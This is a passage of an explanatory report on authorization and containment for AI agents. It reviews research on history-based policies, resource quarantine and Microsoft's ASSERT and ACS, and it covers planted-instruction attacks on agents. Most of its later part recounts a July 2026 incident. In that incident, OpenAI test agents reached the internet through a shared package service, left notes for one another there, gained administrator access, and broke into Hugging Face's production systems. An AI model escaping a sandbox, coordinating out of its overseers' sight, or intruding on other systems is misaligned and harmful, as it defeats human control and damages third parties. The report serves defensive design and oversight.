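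Chen and colleagues propose writing the rules once and having a compiler generate the version for each location. Each version carries a fingerprint of the source, so software can detect outdated versions. Their position paper includes prototypes but no results from real agent deployments. They concede that the approach isn't worth the effort for a single model with a single tool.

Generating every rule from one source keeps the checks consistent, but it also copies any mistake into all of them. If somebody lists an attacker's domain as internal, every check will allow the salary email. The same problem arises when several enforcement points query one decision service. A company that wants the mail service to catch such mistakes should therefore give it at least one simple restriction that doesn't depend on the shared rules.

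Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, propose a safer way to combine central and local rules. The data's owner sets the maximum permissions, and the team that builds an agent can only narrow them. A mistake by that team might block useful work, but it can't give the agent access that the owner withheld. Their software sits between the agent and its tools, and can also remove sensitive records or fields from a response before the model reads them.

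The researchers, who work at the software company Redpanda, tested a simplified version with four models and simulated business systems. Across 3,621 trials, the share in which protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action took effect, fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. A measure that counted only work that was both useful and safe rose by 21.8 percentage points. The trade-off seems worthwhile for sensitive data, though a company should expect complaints about blocked work. The researchers assumed that every call passed through the software, so the tests don't measure how often an agent would find a way around it.

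Another difficulty is that whoever provides a check may not benefit from it. Surapani and colleagues point out that tool operators do much of the work while the companies deploying agents gain the accountability. They compare this with the slow adoption of email authentication. PAuth has the same problem, since each server's operator pays for the translation. A company can order its own HR team to install a check, but it may not be able to make an outside mail provider do the same.

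Some actions don't need all these layers. If the calendar assistant only ever summarizes meetings, a read-only calendar account is enough, as long as the assistant can't obtain another account. The more elaborate combination of checks is worth considering for actions that the agent sometimes has a good reason to take, such as emailing a summary to someone outside the company.

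## Policies that miss sequences of actions and newly acquired accounts

An authorization service can check every tool call, answer each query correctly and still permit a bad outcome. Suppose an applicant who paid a $400 fee asks the permit office for $300 back. The service denies a $300 refund because it exceeds the $200 limit, but then allows two refunds of $150. The agent could do this without bad intentions, because splitting the refund is an obvious way to finish the task.

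Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many of the violations organizations care about are properties of a sequence of actions, not of any single action. They therefore define a policy as a function of everything the agent has done so far:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including registered details such as its purpose and owner. P is the path, the list of steps the agent has completed in this task, and s\* is the proposed next action. Σ is the state of the organization, which holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read which kinds of data. The policy returns the probability that s\* would violate it, though most practical policies return only 0 or 1.

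Ordinary access control is a special case that uses the agent's identity and the type of action and ignores the rest. The permit office's Cedar rule does slightly better because it also reads the amount, but it still ignores P and Σ. A rule that adds up the refunds on each payment gives a different answer:

| Proposed refund | Rule for a single call | Rule for the total |
|---|---|---|
| First $150 | 150 ≤ 200, allow | 0 + 150 = 150, allow |
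| Second $150 | 150 ≤ 200, allow | 150 + 150 = 300, deny |

The permit office needs to keep the refund total in Σ, attached to the payment. If the service instead calculates the total from P, an applicant who returns the next day starts a new task with an empty path and can get another $150. *Bounded Agents* has a similar limitation. Its infrastructure sets ceilings on matters such as irreversible effects and computing cost when a session begins, and the agent can't raise them. These ceilings would stop a long run of refunds in one session but not one refund in each of several sessions.

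As with the one-item purchase shared by two agents, the service has to check and update the total in a single step. Kaptein and colleagues describe software from the company Kyvvu in which shared state can lag briefly behind events, and they acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. *Agenra* (2026), a language for rules that depend on earlier actions, is stricter. A lock holds back the next call until the system has processed the previous result, and an allowed call that fails still counts against the limit. The delay matters little for a refund, but it might be too long for an agent that makes hundreds of harmless lookups.

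Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of several policies into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each give a 5% chance of a violation, the combined score is about 40%, which might block an action that no policy would block on its own. The formula gives the true probability only if the violations are independent, and they often won't be. The paper has no experiments and describes calibrating the scores as the central open problem. For now, the permit office is better off with yes-or-no rules.

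### A rule about history needs a reliable history

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested history rules on recorded agent runs. Each of their five general rules required an earlier approval for one kind of risky action. The rule for destructive actions, such as deleting a file, was:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

This means that somebody must have approved every destructive action before it happens. The five rules together flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, so a banking agent would be nearly useless if the rules blocked everything they flagged.

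Most of these problems came from the recordings, which contained no approvals. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type and performed no better than a list of forbidden words. Without a record of earlier refunds, a limit on total refunds has the opposite problem and allows every small refund.

The history can also be false. Kekatos and colleagues tried a rule that checked where a payee's details had come from, and found that one planted line of text defeated it in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by tying the details to the specific lookup that produced them, which neither reduced detection nor increased false alarms. The permit office should likewise get its record of earlier refunds from the payment system, not from the agent's conversation.

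One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies requires a human approval somewhere in the path before a high-risk agent takes an external action. Read literally, the policy would let a clerk's approval of one refund allow all later refunds in the same task. Kekatos and colleagues suggest binding an approval to a particular object and a limited period, so the clerk would approve a $300 refund on one payment, for today only.

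A clerk asked to confirm every refund has the same problem as the Cedar rule if the clerk sees only the latest call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an outside auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

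In an experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about such requests. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% with a display that linked the file to its sources. The difference between the last two could be chance, but showing the history clearly helped. An automatic monitor that traced files to their sources did better still, detecting 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Human approval is therefore more useful as a second check on a history rule than as a replacement for one.

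### An account that nobody assessed

The rules so far depend on somebody knowing what each of the agent's tools and credentials can do, but an agent can obtain new ones while it runs. Suppose the permit office lets its agent rent one temporary cloud machine, for up to $20, to recalculate fees after a pricing error. The service checks the provider and the price and allows the call. The provider delivers a working machine for $12, but with an administrator's credential and unrestricted internet access.

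Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that the payment, the order and the delivery can all be correct in such a case. The same permitted call could have returned a harmless machine, so no check made before the call can tell the two apart unless the provider guarantees an upper limit on what it will deliver. Cloud companies already deal with part of the problem. AWS, for example, requires separate permission to attach an identity to a new machine. Zhu and Wang want one procedure that also covers free accounts, credentials and newly created agents:

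1. **Quarantine.** A broker receives whatever the provider returns and keeps it in a vault. The agent gets no password or key.
2. **Resolution.** Software asks the provider what the new resource can actually do, including its roles, network access and ability to create further credentials. If the provider leaves something out, the software assumes the most that the provider could have granted. If it can't establish a maximum, the resource stays in quarantine.
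3. **The combined check.** The broker adds the new powers to those already active under the same owner and policy, then checks the total.
4. **Activation.** The broker repeats the checks against the latest information and gives the agent a reference that works only through the broker. Each later use needs its own single-use permit.

The third step catches problems that a separate check of each resource would miss. A policy might let an agent hold permission to read sensitive files or to publish on the web, but not both. It might also allow only one helper agent. An agent that tries to sign up for four free helpers under different names would stay within any spending limit, but the broker would match the names to one owner and reject the second helper. A credential may also keep working after its purchase is refunded, so the broker keeps counting it until the provider confirms that nobody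 can use it.

#### What the tests established

Zhu and Wang tested five kinds of resource: paid services, usage quotas, computers, credentials and new agents. Their software accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It rejected 25 of those at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 when the agent tried to use the resource. A separately written checker reached the same decisions. The whole procedure typically took about two milliseconds, excluding network and storage delays.

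Another test sent calls from components of two coding tools, Codex and Gemini CLI, to software that created containers on a local machine. Both ordinary cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts started an unauthorized container. No language model chose the calls, and no outside provider was involved.

These results show that the software follows its specification. The rule of three can't give a failure rate from the 40 out of 40 result, because the researchers designed the cases instead of sampling them at random from real use. The design's mathematical proofs rest on 11 assumptions, including that every new resource passes through the broker. That assumption fails if a script can sign up for a free account on the open internet and keep the password, because the broker never receives anything to quarantine. The office would still need the restricted network that aiAuthZ uses.

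The second step probably takes the most work to build. Zhu and Wang examined 32 parts of public specifications and other sources, including standards for agent payments and MCP, and none contained all the information needed to activate a resource. So someone has to write and maintain software that determines the real powers of each provider's products. A deployer with one agent may find it easier to forbid new accounts.

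### ASSERT, and two projects called ACS

A company also needs a way to find gaps in its rules. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced an open-source tool for this, ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing). According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, the tool uses a language model to turn a plain-language requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviors, which people can edit. It then generates test conversations that vary along dimensions the developer chooses, runs them on the agent and records the tool calls. Another language model judges each record against the list and identifies the action that justified its verdict.

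ASSERT finds violations, and a companion Microsoft project, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), can block them. ACS was formerly Agent Shield, according to Geordie AI's *Geordie Extends Microsoft Partnership to Support Agent Control Specification*. It defines eight points at which the program hosting an agent can request a decision, including before and after each tool call. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes software that evaluates rules in Rego or Cedar at those points and denies the action if an error occurs. The host program has to carry out the decision.

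ACS keeps no record of earlier requests. Microsoft explains that the host must supply any session information a rule depends on, including earlier tool calls and approvals. ACS can enforce the permit office's limit on total refunds, but if the host leaves out the first $150 refund, ACS will allow the second.

The other ACS, the Agent Control Standard, became public on May 27, 2026, according to Fogel (2026), whose company, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor. OWASP (2026), a community that publishes widely used security guidance, announced in September that its GenAI Security Project had received the standard as a donation. The announcement did not mention Microsoft's specification, which is a separate project with similar aims. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose intervention points and how portable policies can use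 them. Zhu and Wang write that it specifies the messages between an agent and a "Guardian" and leaves the rules to the Guardian, whereas Microsoft's project includes software that evaluates them. A buyer whose vendor promises "ACS support" should ask which one the vendor means and whether the product requests a decision before every call.

### The bank agent with one good gate

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* applies both tools to a demonstration agent for bank customer support. The agent was required to have verified authorization before it read or changed the data of any customer or account in a sensitive risk tier. It had a well-tested check for deposit accounts, but developers later added services for loans, brokerage accounts and client records that never called the check.

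ASSERT generated conversations about all four kinds of record. A developer could then open a failed case and find a loan lookup with no authorization before it. Microsoft repaired the policy with a rule based on the risk tier, which every service reported, so the rule didn't have to name each service. On the same 72 test prompts, the rate of forbidden behavior was 8% with the original agent, 6% with a stricter prompt and 0% with the new rule. None of the three blocked permitted behavior.

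The drop from 8% to 6% may mean very little. In Microsoft's own validation of ASSERT, the judging models typically agreed with people in 80–90% of cases, so judging errors could account for a difference that small. The drop to zero is more convincing because it has a clear mechanism, though 72 artificial prompts can't rule out rare failures.

The original 8% is also surprisingly low for an agent with no check on three of its four kinds of record. Some prompts probably asked for permitted work, and the model may have refused others on its own. The recorded tool calls are therefore better evidence of the missing check than the percentage is.

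The new rule can also miss records, because Microsoft's published code treats a record with no risk tier as "standard", which isn't sensitive. If the bank adds a service whose developers forget that field, the rule will miss its records, much as the old check missed the loans. The software denies on errors, but that won't help, because a missing field with a default value isn't an error. Treating a missing tier as sensitive would be safer.

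Microsoft's second problem had no such field to check. Some users claimed authority they hadn't proved and pressed the agent to act. A stricter prompt and a classifier (a model that sorts requests into kinds) each reduced forbidden behavior to 0% on 120 new cases. But the agent mishandled permitted requests in 47% of cases with the stricter prompt and 27% with the classifier. The classifier was the better choice, and it did no worse than the original agent on this measure, though a bank would be unlikely to accept a 27% error rate.

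To test the refund limit with ASSERT, the permit office would have to include repeated refunds and separate sessions among the dimensions it varies. Microsoft warns that vague requirements produce vague tests and that ASSERT's results are not a compliance certification.

### Which rules the service can hold for everyone

A shared service can keep accurate records and avoid guessing whatever the agent's task, but it can't determine which totals or combinations of actions would harm a particular department.

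| Subject | The shared service, for all agents | The deployer, for its own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | Keep totals across sessions and update them before the next decision | Decide whether $200 applies per refund, per payment or per applicant |
| Approvals | Accept an approval only for the action and period it names | Decide who may approve what |
| Sensitive data | Record what each agent has read, and deny a call if a required label is missing | Assign the labels and say which combinations are forbidden |
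| New accounts and credentials | Quarantine them and determine their real powers | Say which ones the task needs, and the most they may do |

Some of the deployer's rules can later become shared rules. If several departments forbid the same combination of reading and publishing, the platform team can offer that rule as a template. Kaptein and colleagues recommend templates because most policies are simple thresholds that a compliance officer could fill in without programming. Each department would still have to choose the threshold and test it with its other rules.

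### When to assess again

Kaptein and colleagues store a fingerprint of each agent's definition and compare it with the running version at the start of every task. If somebody has changed the instructions or added a tool, the fingerprints differ and the agent has to be registered again. The check takes little effort and should catch most changes that the deployer makes. But it can miss a new kind of record available through an existing tool, a cloud role that gains permissions, or a new model version under an old name. It also can't detect an account that the agent acquires during a task.

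The better trigger is any change in the effects the agent can have or in the facts its rules depend on. The permit office's change control should already cover new tools, model versions and refund limits. It should also cover new credentials, new helper agents, new services behind existing tools, and changes to how the payment system reports earlier refunds.

Some of these events can be handled without another meeting. In Zhu and Wang's design, a change to the policy, the agent's identity or the resource automatically voids the old permits, and the broker checks the resource again before anyone can use it. This is enough for a temporary machine of a kind the office has already assessed. When the first machine of a new kind appears, a person needs to decide what it may do. The broker can quarantine it until then while the agent continues to handle ordinary refunds.

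## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: a network restriction that depended on a shared internal service

Zhu and Wang's broker works only if an agent can't reach the open internet by another route. In July 2026, OpenAI relied on a network restriction to block such routes for agents it was testing. The agents got past it through a service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

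### The one service the agents could reach

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Most ran on an internal research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox, and in its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with network access limited to installing software packages.

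Packages are ready-made pieces of code, and most come from public sites. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, to avoid connecting the sandboxes to those sites. The sandboxes requested packages from Artifactory, which could download them from the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that this was meant to reduce direct external access and improve reliability. Many sandboxes used the same credential to log in to Artifactory.

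The agents therefore had no direct internet connection, but they could connect to a service that did. Previously unknown flaws in that service let the agents use its connection for their own requests.

### A repair, a second flaw and the disclosures

Agents had misused the package service before July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they began leaving notes for one another there in May and first used it to reach the internet on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

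On July 4, heavy use by the agents crashed the service. Investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known flaw. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, and it resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same service.

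| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 10 | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent, without knowing who ran it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own network |
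| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that they were already revoked, and OpenAI realized, almost by accident, that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for about a week.

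Hugging Face noticed sooner, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security signals. The company then had trouble investigating because the commercial models it first tried refused to process the attack records. Their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run itself.

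The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to cybersecurity benchmarks. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

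Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

### The direct connection was blocked

The rule against direct internet connections apparently worked. On July 9, an agent took control of the machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package service.

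A simple test would therefore have been reassuring, because an attempt to open an outside website directly from the sandbox would have failed. But a network restriction can also fail through any service it lets the sandbox reach. To find these indirect routes, which OpenAI calls "transitive paths", a tester has to list what the sandbox can reach, then what each of those services can reach, and continue until the list stops growing.

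A test can be misleading even when it checks the right route. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service failed, but another attempt succeeded less than two days later. This supports Anderson's caution about failed attacks.

The package service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The first site the agents reached after the rebuild was a public bug tracker, which suggests that the network did not limit the service to package sites. A firewall rule imposing that limit would have made the flaws less useful to the agents, though they might still have misused an approved site.

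A safer design is to give the sandboxes a package store that has no internet connection and have a separate machine fill it. The drawback is that an agent can't install a package that isn't in the store. That might be a serious problem for research, but the permit office's code tool only calculates partial refunds and probably needs very few packages.

### When a build tool becomes part of the boundary

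Companies normally run a package service for their programmers and automated software builds. These users have little reason to attack it, so an assessor would reasonably check whether outsiders can log in, whether the packages are genuine and whether the service stays available. At OpenAI, the users included thousands of agents instructed to find and exploit software flaws, and some of their tasks may have been impossible to solve as intended.

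The service can acquire this new role without any change to its software. Once a sandbox team adds it to the list of permitted destinations, the sandbox's isolation depends on it, and the team that runs the service may not know. The service's approval could still be valid for software builds. Adding a permitted destination should therefore count as a change to the agent and require a new assessment of the service for that use.

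OpenAI knew that the package service limited direct access to the internet, but it seems to have underestimated what the agents could do to the service. OpenAI's report says the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that giving every agent access to a shared component with a network connection was bad design. Modern browsers, by contrast, have additional defenses because their designers assume that the sandbox will eventually fail. The criticism is fair even though the flaws were previously unknown, because OpenAI could have designed the network on the assumption that the shared service had flaws.

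JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) draws a different lesson, that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. Speed matters, particularly for customers who host the software themselves, because they have to install the update, while JFrog can patch its cloud service for everyone. But the events of July only weakly support ranking speed first. OpenAI repaired the service within about two days of the crash, and agents were using another flaw two days after that. JFrog's other advice, to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach, fits the incident better.

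### One service, two restrictions and 1,200 agents

OpenAI also intended to prevent agents working on separate tasks from communicating. That restriction depended on the package service too, because every agent could reach it and leave information there for others. When the service failed, the agents gained an internet connection and a way to tell one another about it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of agents were launched. About 1,200 of them communicated through the shared service, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

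With that many agents, even a flaw that is hard to find is unlikely to stay hidden. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding it. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

If the agents share a service where they can leave notes, one agent's discovery can help all of them, whereas proper separation would limit the benefit to the agent that made it. A company that tests a sandbox with a single agent could therefore seriously underestimate the risk of running thousands.

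The shared service also kept information between runs. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access.

### Independent barriers and shared ones

Suppose a company has two barriers between an agent and the internet, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). If both depend on the same service and fail whenever it does, they can fail together as often as once in 100 times, in which case the second barrier adds no protection.

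Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Let c be the probability that a shared service fails and disables both barriers. Let q be the probability that a barrier fails for a reason of its own, independently of the other barrier. Then

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c)q²

The table keeps each barrier's total failure rate at 1% and changes only how much of it comes from the shared service.

| Failure rate of the shared service (c) | Both barriers fail |
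|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 925 |
| 0.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |

Even in the second row, where the shared service causes only a tenth of each barrier's failures, a joint failure is almost 11 times as likely as with independent barriers. Finding and removing a shared dependency can therefore reduce the risk of joint failure more than making either barrier slightly more reliable.

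These figures describe accidents better than attacks. A barrier with an undiscovered flaw may hold for months, then fail every time once an agent finds the flaw. Agents can also defeat barriers one at a time. The agent on July 9 took over its host machine before it dealt with the network, although OpenAI argues that agents facing several independent controls must circumvent them all simultaneously. Independent barriers still help, because each one takes extra work to defeat and gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

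### What the two companies changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and removed Artifactory from the research environment that the agents had used. It is adding separate network controls around each high-risk sandbox and around the cluster that hosts it. Under a new requirement described in OpenAI's summary, a compromise of one supporting service must not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI is also repeatedly testing the isolation with its own models, and has set clearer rules for when staff must pause a run.

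High-risk workloads can still use a cached internet service when a specific task requires it. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face with credentials they had found online, so a cache can let agents make changes on external sites as well as read stored pages. If both new layers of network control make an exception for the same cache, they are not independent for traffic that passes through it. The cache should be assessed at least as carefully as the package service it partly replaces.

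After the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend, Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also added stricter controls on its clusters and improved its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The agents had found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset, so protection had depended partly on users keeping their credentials secret. But users could do nothing about the flaws in Hugging Face's servers.

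### What the public record leaves unknown

OpenAI says it "had tested and validated this sandbox" before the incident. It doesn't say who did the testing, or whether they treated the package service as something an agent might attack. It hasn't published any earlier assessment of the service, or said whether anyone formally accepted the risk of letting these agents use it, so other companies can't tell whether OpenAI skipped a test of the service or ran one that was too weak.

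The account of how the restriction failed comes mainly from OpenAI. JFrog confirms that the flaws were previously unknown and that OpenAI hosted the software itself. Hugging Face has published its own evidence about the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues had access to OpenAI's staff and records, but their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs, and they did not check OpenAI's technical report.

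It is also unclear why the May warning signs did not reach the people who handled the July outage. They repaired the service without understanding that agents had been using it to communicate, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how that happened.
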